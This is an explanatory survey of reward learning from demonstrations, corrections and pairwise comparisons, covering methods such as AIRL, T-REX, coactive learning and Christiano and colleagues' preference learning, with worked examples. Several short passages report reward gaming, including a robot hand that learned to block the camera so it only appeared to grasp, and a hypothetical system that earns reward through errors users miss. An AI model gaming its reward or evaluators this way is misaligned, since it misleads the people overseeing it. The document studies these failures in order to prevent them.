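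GAIL produces good imitators but no lasting reward, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out. Once the policy behaves exactly like the demonstrator, the best discriminator can only guess, and it outputs 0.5 for everything. Their own method, AIRL, gives the discriminator a fixed form:

$$D(s, a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

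The policy's probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ is known, so the network only has to learn $f$. In the two-route example, suppose the policy starts by choosing each route half the time. The best discriminator gives route A a probability of $0.8/(0.8 + 0.5)$, or 0.62, of coming from the demonstrator, so $e^{f}$ is 0.8. Once the policy also takes A 80% of the time, $D$ falls to 0.5 for that route, but $e^{f}$ is still 0.8. For route B, $e^{f}$ is 0.2 throughout. The difference in $f$ between the routes is $\ln 4$, the same difference in reward that the choice model gave with $\beta = 1$.

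Even so, this $f$ is a poor reward to reuse, because it only records how likely the demonstrator was to take each action in each place. Imagine a reward learned in the corridor that pays 3 points for the command "forward". If someone rewires the robot so that this command moves it back, the reward still pays for the command, and the robot ends up at the wrong end. A reward for being on the fifth square would survive the rewiring. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into a reward for the state and a potential-based shaping term of the kind that leaves the best policy unchanged:

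$$f(s, s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The shaping term can absorb whatever depends on how this environment works, and $g$ is kept for later use. In an environment without randomness, $g$ provably equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state and the environment satisfies a technical condition on how its states connect.

After learning the reward, they changed the environment. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run, and the researchers then disabled and shrank its two front legs. A policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to turn round and crawl with its back legs, and scored 130. One trained on the true reward scored 316. The policy copied from GAIL scored −59 and did not move forward, although it had run nearly as well as the demonstrator on four good legs. An adversarial version of guided cost learning also failed,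 scoring about −43. In principle this method yields a reward, but it evaluates whole trajectories at once, and in these experiments it barely learned even the original tasks.

AIRL's reward is therefore the only reusable one of the three, but restricting it to states can lower performance. When nothing changed between training and testing, AIRL and GAIL did about equally well, but the restriction cut AIRL's score on one of the four tasks from 1,839 to 892. A reward that depends only on the state can't, for example, directly penalize a robot for wasted effort.

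### Doing better than the teacher

All of these methods search for a reward that makes the demonstrations look good, so if the demonstrator drives badly, the policy learns to drive badly too. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by ranking the demonstrations from worst to best. Its method, T-REX, uses the Bradley-Terry formula to train a neural network to give a higher total reward to the better of two demonstrations. If one robot walked 5 metres and a better one walked 10, a reward for distance explains the ranking and implies that 50 metres would be better still. A reward of zero gives both demonstrations the same total, so it can't explain any ranking.

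For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues took 12 recordings of a learning program at different stages of its training and ranked them by true score. They cut about 6,000 pairs of short clips from these recordings (longer ones for one game) and trained the reward network on the screen images, with the score hidden. They then trained a policy on the learned reward. The table compares the policy's true score with those of the best demonstration and GAIL.

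| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 370 |

T-REX outscored the best demonstration in seven games, and more than doubled its score in four. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of three training runs. The largest gain, in Q*bert, is also the least convincing. The learned reward was a poor guide to the true score of better play, and the policy happened to find a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge of the board. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner. In Hero, the policy never scored a point.

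Rankings don't have to be perfect. In a simulated hopping task, T-REX still worked when about 15% of pairs were in the wrong order. When paid workers ranked the Atari recordings, their rankings matched the true scores on 63 to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. It also worked on the simulated robots without anyone ranking the recordings, by assuming that a learner's later recordings were better than its earlier ones. With recordings of novice human players, ranked by true score, it clearly beat the best player in three of five games.

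### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann raised a more basic objection. Behaviour depends on both what a person wants and how they turn wants into actions, but observers see only the actions. The demonstrator who takes route A 80% of the time might have $\beta = 1$ and $w = 3.39$. The same behaviour fits $\beta = -1$ and $w = 0.61$, which describes someone who hardly minds rough ground and usually picks the worse route. It also fits someone who takes A 80% of the time out of habit, whatever $w$ is.

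Armstrong and Mindermann argued that when several explanations fit a person's behaviour equally well, choosing the simplest doesn't help to identify what the person wants, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. One is that the person is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what they did. A realistic explanation is longer because it has to describe both the person's preferences and their biases. They concluded that the observer needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which behaviour alone can't supply.

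Such assumptions are often easy to defend. Nearly everyone would accept that a driver with two smooth roads to the same place prefers the shorter one. If the driver takes it 88% of the time, this assumption makes $\beta$ equal to 1 and rules out the theory that the driver prefers worse routes. Rankings like those in T-REX also add outside information, since they identify the poor demonstrations. These additions answer the objection in practice, though they are the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann said were necessary. This answer is less convincing where people disagree about whether a behavior, such as working through every weekend, is a mistake.

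Even a roughly correct model of the demonstrator may not be good enough. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly how far a demonstrator can depart from each of the standard models before the inferred reward becomes faulty. In a follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the size of the error and concluded that very mild departures can make it very large.

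In the two-route example with $\beta = 1$, the inferred $w$ is 6.60 if the demonstrator takes A 99% of the time and 8.91 if they take it 99.9% of the time. A change of less than one percentage point in behaviour, which might be a recording error, changes $w$ by 2.3. The same change near 50% would change $w$ by less than 0.04, so the estimate is most sensitive to small errors when the demonstrator is most consistent.

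The inferred reward also depends on how patient the observer assumes the person is. Suppose a person discounts the future at $\gamma = 0.9$ per step and is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a meal ten steps away. The meal is worth $1/0.9^{10}$, or about 2.87. An observer who assumes $\gamma = 0.99$ concludes that it is worth only about 1.11.

Skalse and Abate's result shows what can go wrong, but does not measure how often it does with real people. The risk also depends on how the reward is used. Abbeel and Ng's policy performs about as well as the demonstrator even if the weights are wrong, as long as the features cover what matters. The risk is greater when a designer uses the reward in a new setting, as with the robot at the junction, or trains a policy to go far beyond the demonstrations. Even perfect data would not remove the risk entirely, because complete knowledge of optimal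 behaviour still leaves the reward undetermined, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

### Demonstrations for language models

Language models usually learn from demonstrations by copying them through *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to predict each next word of answers that experts have written. During training the model always continues an expert's text, but in use it continues its own, so an early mistake may leave it with text unlike any in the experts' answers. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this weakness as a reason to infer a reward instead. Their method adapts adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to experts' written reasoning and learns a reward for the reasoning process as well as the final answer.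 The method is meant for tasks where a reward is hard to define or obtain. Writing legal arguments is one such task, because few programs can check them.

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) use a much simpler reward in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. Their method, PARED, describes each response by a small set of features and trains a small discriminator to tell experts' responses from the model's own. The discriminator then supplies the reward, which is used either to pick the best of several responses or to train the model further. They report that PARED improved both a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning and one that had not. It can also train a single model to adapt its answers to different audiences' preferences.

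A short list of features makes the reward easy to inspect, but, as with Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, the features must cover everything the true reward depends on. Suppose the features were length, tone and number of examples. Once the model's responses matched the experts' on all three, the discriminator could not tell them apart, even if the experts' answers were true and the model's were false.

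*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) makes the reward readable in another way, by having a language model write it as a computer program. The system generates many programs and improves them by evolutionary search, keeping those that best account for the expert's trajectories. The researchers tested it on simulated robots, a grid world with written instructions and tasks in Android apps. They report that policies trained on the resulting rewards did well even compared with policies trained on the true reward. Several programs can still fit the same demonstrations, but an engineer can read a program and may notice, for instance, that it rewards opening a menu that the expert just happened to open every time.

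## How is a reward inferred from corrections?

A person demonstrating a task has to do all of it reasonably well, while a person correcting a system only has to notice that something is wrong and change it. They might push a robot's arm aside, take over by remote control, tell the robot what to do differently, or edit a sentence in a summary.

Corrections also provide different evidence from demonstrations. A demonstration suggests that one behaviour is good compared with everything else the person could have done, while a correction suggests that the new behaviour is better than the one the system was about to carry out or had just produced. The new behaviour may still be far from ideal. A correction also shows that the person thought the change was worth the trouble, and its timing is evidence about when things went wrong.

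### From a push to new weights

Most robot arms that work near people treat a push as a disturbance. They usually use *impedance control*, which makes the arm behave like a spring, giving way when someone pushes it and returning to its planned path when they let go. If the robot is carrying a cup too high above a table, the person has to hold the arm down for the whole movement.

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, used the push to change the robot's reward while it was still carrying the cup. As in Abbeel and Ng's work, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, where $\Phi(\xi)$ is the total of each feature along the path $\xi$. The robot follows the best path under its current weights. At every time step at which someone pushes it, it does the following:

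1. Spread the push over the planned path to estimate the whole path the person would prefer.
2. Compare the feature totals of the two paths.
3. Move each weight by a fixed step size times the difference in its feature.
4. Plan a new path with the new weights.

The first step is needed because a push acts at one moment, while the reward depends on the whole path. The robot calculates the preferred path $\xi_H$ from the planned path $\xi_R$ as

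$$\xi_H = \xi_R + \mu A^{-1} U$$

where $U$ is the force at the moment of the push and zero at all other moments, and $\mu$ sets how far a given force moves the path. The matrix $A$ links neighbouring points, so that they move together while the two ends stay in place.

Suppose the path has three points between its fixed ends, each at height 4, for a total of 12. A push lowers the middle point by 2.5. With the matrix that Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) used in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, the longer account of this work, the shift tapers off evenly towards the ends. The points on either side drop by 1.25 each, and the total height falls to 7. The weights then change by

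$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\left[\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\right]$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, the weight on height falls by $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$. If the weight started at zero, it is now $-0.5$, so the robot loses reward for carrying the cup high and lowers the rest of its path without further pushing.

The rule resembles the gradient in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which is the demonstrated features minus the features the model expects. Here the planned path replaces the expected features. Bajcsy and colleagues derived it from the choice model, by assuming that the person picks $\xi_H$ with probability proportional to

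$$\exp\left(\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi_H) - k\lVert \xi_H - \xi_R \rVert^2\right)$$

where the second term is the effort of moving the arm. After some approximations, the best estimate following one push is the $\theta$ that maximises

$$\theta \cdot \left[\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\right] - \frac{1}{2\eta}\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the initial weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives the rule. The step size therefore expresses how unsure the designer was about the initial weights. The effort term drops out because it doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the rule makes no use of the fact that the person found the push worth making.

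Ten people tried the method on a real robot arm carrying a cup. The arm tilted the cup in one task, carried it too high in another, and passed over a laptop in the third. Participants spent less time pushing and used less force than with impedance control, and the robot's path was closer to the intended one. On a seven-point scale, they rated the robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for impedance control. They did not find the robot more predictable, and one said that after a hard push it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode."

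The study's conditions were easy. The researchers chose the goal and showed participants the desired path, so the study didn't test whether pushes reveal people's own preferences. The robot also had only one unknown weight to learn in each task.

### One push, several features

A person who pushes an arm down rarely moves it straight down. Suppose the push that lowered the cup also moved it away from the person, raising the total distance from 5 to 6. The rule then raises the weight on distance by 0.1, although the person didn't care about distance. If the robot can choose between two low paths with a height total of 7, one with a distance total of 5 and one with 8, it scores them at $-3.5 + 0.5 = -3.0$ and $-3.5 + 0.8 = -2.7$. It takes the second path, and the person has to push it back.

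In a 2018 paper, *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, Bajcsy and colleagues proposed updating only the weight on the feature that changed most. In the example, height changed by 5 and distance by 1, so the weight on distance stays at zero and the learned reward doesn't favor the detour. This method requires features on similar scales. If the robot recorded distance in units a tenth as large, the same push would change distance by 10, and the robot would update the weight on distance instead of height. Losey and colleagues rescaled their features for this reason.

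They first tested the idea on a simulated person who tended to accidentally pull the cup towards their own body. This person had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 time steps when the robot updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one weight at a time. With a simulated person who made no mistakes, the two rules did equally well.

Results from twelve real participants were mixed. When both the cup's angle and its height were wrong, updating one feature at a time produced a more accurate reward. When only the height was wrong, this method was better at preserving the correct angle but learned the height less well. This may be because the robot learns nothing about height from a push that tilts the cup more than it lowers it. In both tasks, the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt they had less to undo. However, the researchers found no overall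 difference in the quality of the robot's movements, or in how long and how hard people pushed.

Both rules treat each push as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead interprets several corrections together. If someone lifts the cup over a laptop and then lowers it, the two pushes make more sense taken together than as a change of mind about height.

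### Why small improvements are enough

The update for all weights is almost identical to the one in *coactive learning*, an older method that Shivaswamy and Joachims introduced and Jain and colleagues applied to robot arms. The robot proposes a path, and the user improves it a little, for instance by moving one point, without having to show the best path. The robot then uses this correction to do better next time.

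This works even if every correction is modest. Let $w^*$ be the user's true weights, and let the *regret* of a path be the true reward it loses compared with the best possible path. Suppose each correction recovers at least a fraction $\rho$ of the regret, and that no correction changes the features by more than a distance $D$. If the weights start at zero and each correction adds its feature difference to them, the average regret over $T$ rounds satisfies

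$$\text{average regret} \le \frac{D\,\lVert w^* \rVert}{\rho\sqrt{T}}$$

The proof compares the growth of $w^* \cdot w$ with the growth of the length of $w$. Each correction moves the weights towards the true ones, because it adds its true improvement to $w^* \cdot w$. After $T$ rounds this product is at least $\rho$ times the total regret. The robot had already chosen the best path under its current weights, so the corrected path scores no higher under them. The squared length of $w$ therefore grows by at most $D^2$ per round, and its length after $T$ rounds is at most $D\sqrt{T}$. Since $w^* \cdot w$ can't exceed $\lVert w^* \rVert$ times the length of $w$, the total regret is at most $D\lVert w^* \rVert\sqrt{T}/\rho$. Dividing by $T$ gives the bound on average regret.

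A user whose corrections recover half as much needs four times as many rounds to reach the same bound. The guarantee also holds when corrections accidentally change features the user doesn't care about, as long as each correction is an improvement overall. The robot may learn wrong weights for a while, but later corrections will limit the harm. As with Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, the behaviour becomes good, but the weights may still be wrong.

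The bound does not necessarily apply to pushes on a moving arm, because Losey and colleagues use a formula to estimate the preferred path, and that estimate may be no better than the planned path. The bound is also an average over many rounds, so it gives little assurance that a particular cup of coffee will be delivered safely.

### Adding words to a push

People can remove much of the ambiguity by saying what a push is for. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, in *QuickLAP*, combined physical corrections with speech. A language model picks out the features the speaker means. A second query to a language model estimates how far each weight should shift, $\mu_i$, and how confident it is. If $\Delta\Phi_i$ is the change in feature $i$ caused by the push, the new weight is

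$$\theta_i + \frac{v_i\,\Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i}{\Lambda_i v_i + 1}$$

where $v_i$ is large when the language model is unsure, and $\Lambda_i$ is large for features the speaker didn't mean, which makes their weights hard to move.

Suppose the person who pushes the cup down also says "keep it lower". Let $\Lambda$ be 10 for height and 1,000 for distance. For height, the language model outputs a shift of −1 with $v = 0.1$, so the weight changes by $(-0.5 - 1)/2 = -0.75$. For distance, it outputs a shift of 0 with $v = 10$, and the accidental change in distance moves the weight by only 0.001, compared with 0.1 under the original rule. If the speech is useless and $v$ is very large for height too, the weight on height changes by $-5/10 = -0.5$, the same as for the push alone.

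With simulated users, the method reduced the error in the learned reward by over 70%. The gain was smaller in a study where 15 people corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel and their voice. The average error was 0.58 with steering alone, 0.57 when only speech changed the weights, and 0.46 with both, a reduction of about 21% from steering alone. Simulated users had named the relevant obstacle, but real users often said things like "move to the right lane", which matched none of the robot's features. One participant told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it. In a pilot study with a robot arm, recording and interpreting each spoken correction took about three to six seconds, which could be too slow to keep a cup from spilling.

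### When no known feature explains the correction

All of these updates assume that the robot has a feature for whatever the person cares about. If its only features are height and distance to the person, and someone keeps pushing the cup round a laptop, no choice of weights explains the pushes. The update still changes both weights according to how the pushes happened to change height and distance. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, point out that tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this, because such methods consider which candidate reward is correct and not whether any of them is.

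A robot can instead estimate how well its best candidate explains a correction, and learn less when the fit is poor. The choice model's $\beta$ can serve as this estimate. A person might push the robot round the laptop ten times, with five pushes happening to raise the cup and five to lower it. If height is the only feature and its weight isn't zero, $\beta = 0$ best fits this even split. A robot that multiplied its step size by $\beta$ would correctly learn nothing from these pushes. A low $\beta$ could also mean that the person is clumsy, but repeated pushes in the same place suggest a missing feature.

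The robot can then ask for help. In one method, the person teaches the missing feature by guiding the arm along a few short paths on which the feature's value steadily changes, for example from directly above the laptop outwards. The robot learns a function that fits these paths, adds it to the reward and adjusts the weights. This takes more of the person's time than a push, but the robot can use the new feature elsewhere on its path.

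### What the timing reveals

A person who doesn't intervene also provides evidence, though it is weak. A 2025 method called MILE assumes that people step in when they expect to gain more than some threshold $c$ by doing so. A simple version of this idea is

$$P(\text{intervene}) = F\left(\frac{\text{gain} - c}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $F$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ measures how erratic the person is. With $c = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, a person who could gain 3 points steps in 84% of the time, and one who could gain 1 point does so 16% of the time. A robot that took silence as proof of a perfect path would therefore often be wrong.

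Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used both how and when people intervene. They had 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. From each correction they made two sets of comparisons:

- The corrected path is better than the path the robot would have followed, at each of 30 matching points.
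- Before the intervention, each moment is worse than the one before it, as the person becomes less and less satisfied.

They trained one neural network on each set to estimate how good the robot's behaviour was at each moment. They then tested the networks by using them to infer where the person wanted the object to go and to predict how soon the person would step in. In their initial runs, the network trained on comparisons from after the intervention was better at inferring the goal, while the one trained on comparisons from before it was better at predicting the timing, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.18. Using both networks together worked well on both tests, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data, but it was not significantly better than the best single network on either.

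The researchers tested the networks only on recorded corrections, so it is too early to say how useful this would be on a robot. Training also used the true goal of each task, which a robot in someone's kitchen wouldn't have. The assumption that satisfaction falls steadily is debatable too. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), a similar earlier study, questioned whether people can accurately judge when a correction is necessary. Wang and Fitzgerald cite it for the point that people's interventions don't always match the robot's success or failure. People might interrupt a robot that is doing well because it moves in an unfamiliar way.

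### Takeovers as comparisons

When a person takes over a robot by remote control, they produce a short demonstration that starts from the robot's mistake. HIL-SERL uses these takeovers mainly to train the policy. *PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead turns them into comparisons and learns a score for the robot's movements.

They started with a pretrained robot policy and trained it further on 50 demonstrations for each of four tasks: inserting an Ethernet plug, a USB plug, a SATA connector and a charger. They then froze the policy and collected 50 attempts per task in which a person took over for a total of about 2 to 5 seconds. They cut the takeovers into windows of ten actions, or a third of a second. For each window, they generated the movement the frozen policy would have made from the same starting point, and labelled the person's movement as better. They used these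 pairs to train a neural network to score movements, using the Bradley-Terry formula.

The policy produces each movement by refining random noise in several steps. During use, the system nudges every step towards a higher score. The table gives the average success rate over the four tasks, with 50 trials of each.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 69.0% |
| Guidance from a value function trained on successes and failures | 76.0% |
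| Policy retrained to copy the takeovers | 84.5% |
| PreferenceFlow | 90.5% |
| Best of five movements by the same score | 92.0% |

The method clearly improves on the frozen policy, with 181 successes in 200 against 138. Its advantage over copying the takeovers is less certain. It had 12 more successes in 200, and by a standard test, a difference at least that large would occur about 7% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

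With only the Bradley-Terry training on these comparisons, the robot was unstable until the researchers weakened the guidance, and then it succeeded 69% of the time, no better than the frozen policy. The full method also limits how strongly the score can push the robot, and trains the score to be nearly flat around the demonstrated movements, so that the guidance changes good behaviour very little.

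In these pairs, the better movement always comes from a person and the worse one from the robot, so a network could do well in training by recognising human style. When Tang and colleagues let the network relate the actions within a movement to one another, success fell to 77%. They suspect it had learned to recognise style, though they didn't test this. The score also only ranks movements that start from the same point. It doesn't measure whether the plug is in, so it can't replace the reward for completing the task.

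### Edits to text

An edit to a summary fits the same scheme, with the draft as the planned path and the edited version as the corrected one. The pair can train a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula. An edit also shows where the fault was, unlike a comparison between two summaries. If someone changes "The council voted to keep the library" to "The council voted to close the library", a reward model has to score the two versions differently because of a single word.

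Editing a summary does not always improve it. When people shortened summaries for Stiennon and colleagues, other readers preferred the original about a quarter of the time. Some of those disagreements will be matters of taste, and an edit may still be good evidence of what the editor wants. The reward model gave the edited version the higher score less often than those readers preferred it, so these edits contain information that the model had not learned from ordinary comparisons.

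The length of an edit is a poor measure of how bad the draft was. Two edits can each change one word, but replacing "keep" with "close" corrects a false statement, while replacing "protested" with "demonstrated" barely changes the meaning. Text that the user leaves alone is also ambiguous, because they may have approved it or never read it. If a company rewarded a system for drafts that receive few edits, the system could earn that reward by writing accurate summaries or by making errors that users don't notice. Learning from what people change is therefore safer than rewarding the system when they change nothing.

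## How is a reward learned from comparisons?

Comparing two behaviours requires even less of a person than correcting a system, because they only have to recognise the better one. They don't need to know how to do the task or how to improve what they see. Comparisons therefore suit behaviour that nobody can demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. They can also reveal preferences that demonstrations don't show. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) cites research suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves.

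People could also score each behaviour, but they would have to keep to a stable scale. A labeller who gives a clip 7 out of 10 may give the same clip 9 after an hour of worse ones. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for simulated robots. The researchers also trained reward models on error-free answers from a computer, which were either comparisons or each clip's true total reward. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because the totals varied so much in size, but neither was consistently better on Atari games.

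The drawback of comparisons is that each one provides little information. Bıyık (2022) points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that a demonstration records an action at every step, while a comparison records one choice. A comparison with two possible answers provides at most one bit.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $w \cdot \Phi$, a preference for path A over path B means that

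$$w \cdot \left[\Phi(A) - \Phi(B)\right] > 0$$

Suppose a robot can carry a cup along path A, with a height total of 7 and a distance total of 6, or along path B, with totals of 12 and 5. A person who prefers A has weights for which $-5w_{\text{height}} + w_{\text{distance}}$ is positive. On a graph of the two weights, this rules out everything on one side of a line through the origin. With three features the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes the higher-dimensional equivalent. People make mistakes, so in practice a learner lowers the probability of the weights on the wrong side instead of discarding them.

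### The training loss

A neural network has no short list of weights to rule out, so a computer adjusts it gradually to predict people's choices. The network gives a reward to each step of a clip, and the sum is the clip's predicted return $\hat G$. If a person prefers clip A to clip B, the loss is minus the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of that choice:

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat G_A - \hat G_B)}}$$

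Suppose the predicted returns are 3.2 for A and 2.5 for B. The difference of 0.7 gives a probability of 0.67 that the person chooses A. If they do, the loss is $-\log 0.67 = 0.40$. If they choose B, it is $-\log 0.33 = 1.10$.

Training reduces the loss by moving the two returns further apart or closer together. The strength of the adjustment equals the probability the model gave to the answer the person did not choose, so it is 0.33 if they choose A and 0.67 if they choose B. A label the model already predicts confidently therefore hardly changes the returns.

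Each label applies to a whole clip and doesn't identify the moment that decided the comparison. If labelers consistently prefer clips in which the robot stays up to clips in which it falls, the network can fit the labels only by giving falls a low reward.

### Learning from one-second clips

Researchers had learned rewards from comparisons before 2017, but mostly for small problems or with hand-written features. Christiano and colleagues scaled the approach up to neural networks that learned simulated robotics and Atari games. Three processes ran at the same time:

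1. The policy acts, and reinforcement learning trains it to increase the reward model's predictions.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person chooses the better one. They can also call the clips equal, or skip a pair they can't compare.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far.

The people who compared the pairs were mostly contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. They took three to five seconds per pair, or between 30 minutes and five hours in total for each task.

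In eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward, though the researchers ran the human version only once per task. On a four-legged robot, policies trained on human comparisons did clearly better than those trained on error-free comparisons generated from the true reward. The instructions had asked people to prefer a robot that stood upright, which proved to be useful reward shaping.

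The seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, a learner trained on the true score rarely passes another car by chance, so it has little to learn from. Labellers rewarded any progress towards passing, and the policy trained on their choices beat the one trained on the true score. In Q*bert, the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

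The method also taught behaviours for which no reward existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which produced a much less elegant backflip.

However, people can only reward what they see. In another of OpenAI's tasks, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to move between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. More comparisons from the same camera angle would have reinforced the reward model's mistake.

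The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start of training, the reward model was not trained on the situations that a better policy would reach. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they played endless rallies. The same problem occurs with language models, and the reward model in Meta's CharacterFlywheel project was out of date within a month. The number of comparisons a project needs therefore depends on how much its policy changes, as well as on the task.

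### Choosing which pairs to show

The cup example shows how much the choice of question affects the number of answers needed. Doubling both weights doesn't change which path is better, so only their direction matters, and the candidates lie on a circle. If every question splits the remaining directions in half, ten correct answers narrow them down to $360/2^{10}$, or 0.35 degrees. If every question divides the circle along a random line, $n$ answers leave $360/(n + 1)$ degrees on average. Ten answers then leave 33 degrees, and reaching 0.35 degrees takes 1,023.

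Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) applied this principle in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Their learner generates pairs of trajectories for a person to compare, choosing each pair so that the answer should rule out as large a volume of candidate weights as possible. In a driving simulator, it found the intended reward faster than methods that did not choose or generate their questions this way.

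A question that splits the candidates evenly can still be a bad one. Suppose all a robot has to go on is that someone wants it to move at between 0 and 10 metres per second. Offering a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 splits that range evenly, but nobody can tell those speeds apart. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that the volume criterion gives its highest possible score to a choice between two identical trajectories. The learner can't predict the answer, but only because the person has to guess.

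They proposed choosing the question with the largest *information gain*:

$$H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\left[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\right]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is how unsure the person would be. Suppose two candidate rewards are equally plausible but disagree about which of two paths is better. If each scores its better path 1 point higher, the person picks the path they prefer 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$, and the question is worth $1 - 0.84 = 0.16$ bits. The question is worth 0.94 bits if the paths are 5 points apart, and a question about identical paths is worth 0 bits.

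In four simulated tasks, simulated users gave an average of 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers under this rule, compared with 5.1 to 6.0 under the volume rule, and the robot learned faster. Real participants also found the questions easier. In the two tasks where the researchers asked about preference, participants preferred the behaviour learned under this rule. The robot can use the same calculation to stop asking when no remaining question is worth the trouble of answering.

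Choosing good questions takes computing time, so a person may have to wait between them. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, reduced the delay by choosing several questions at once. A robot already at work can ask fewer questions if it asks only when the answer would affect what it does next. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, tested this in simulated driving. Their system scored higher with fewer questions than systems that asked at random or whenever they were uncertain.

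Choosing which pairs to compare is a less reliable way to reduce the number of comparisons needed when the reward is a large neural network. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and showed people the pairs on which the three disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random. They called the method a crude approximation, since disagreement between three networks only roughly indicates how informative an answer would be.

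### Do people compare outcomes or decisions?

The standard loss assumes that people prefer the clip with more total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that this is often wrong. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall in one clip but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first clip has more total reward because only the scrape has been penalised, but most viewers would probably prefer the second.

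Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, the return that the robot's choices have thrown away. If actions have predictable results, this is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best return obtainable from state $s$. In the corridor of five squares, $V^*$ is 97 on the first square and 99 on the third. A robot that walks from the first square to the third earns −2 and has a regret of $97 - (-2 + 99) = 0$. One that walks from the third square back to the first also earns −2, but its regret is $99 - (-2 + 97) = 4$. A model based on total reward predicts that people will choose between these clips at random. A model based on regret predicts that 98% will choose the robot that walks towards the goal.

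Comparisons based on total reward can miss errors that comparisons based on regret would reveal. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points to every step in the corridor, so that an ordinary step earns 1 point instead of losing 1. Two clips of the same length gain the same amount, so comparing their total rewards cannot reveal the error. But the robot now earns more by never arriving. Comparisons based on regret would reveal the error because it changes which moves are best. Knox and colleagues suggest that this weakness of total-reward comparisons partly explains why researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, often make every run the same length.

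To find out how people judge, the researchers taught participants to drive a delivery van around a grid, with rewards expressed in dollars. They then collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The regret model predicted the choices better than the total-reward model and led to better policies, even though the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the total-reward model, which produced policies worse than random movement without those pairs.

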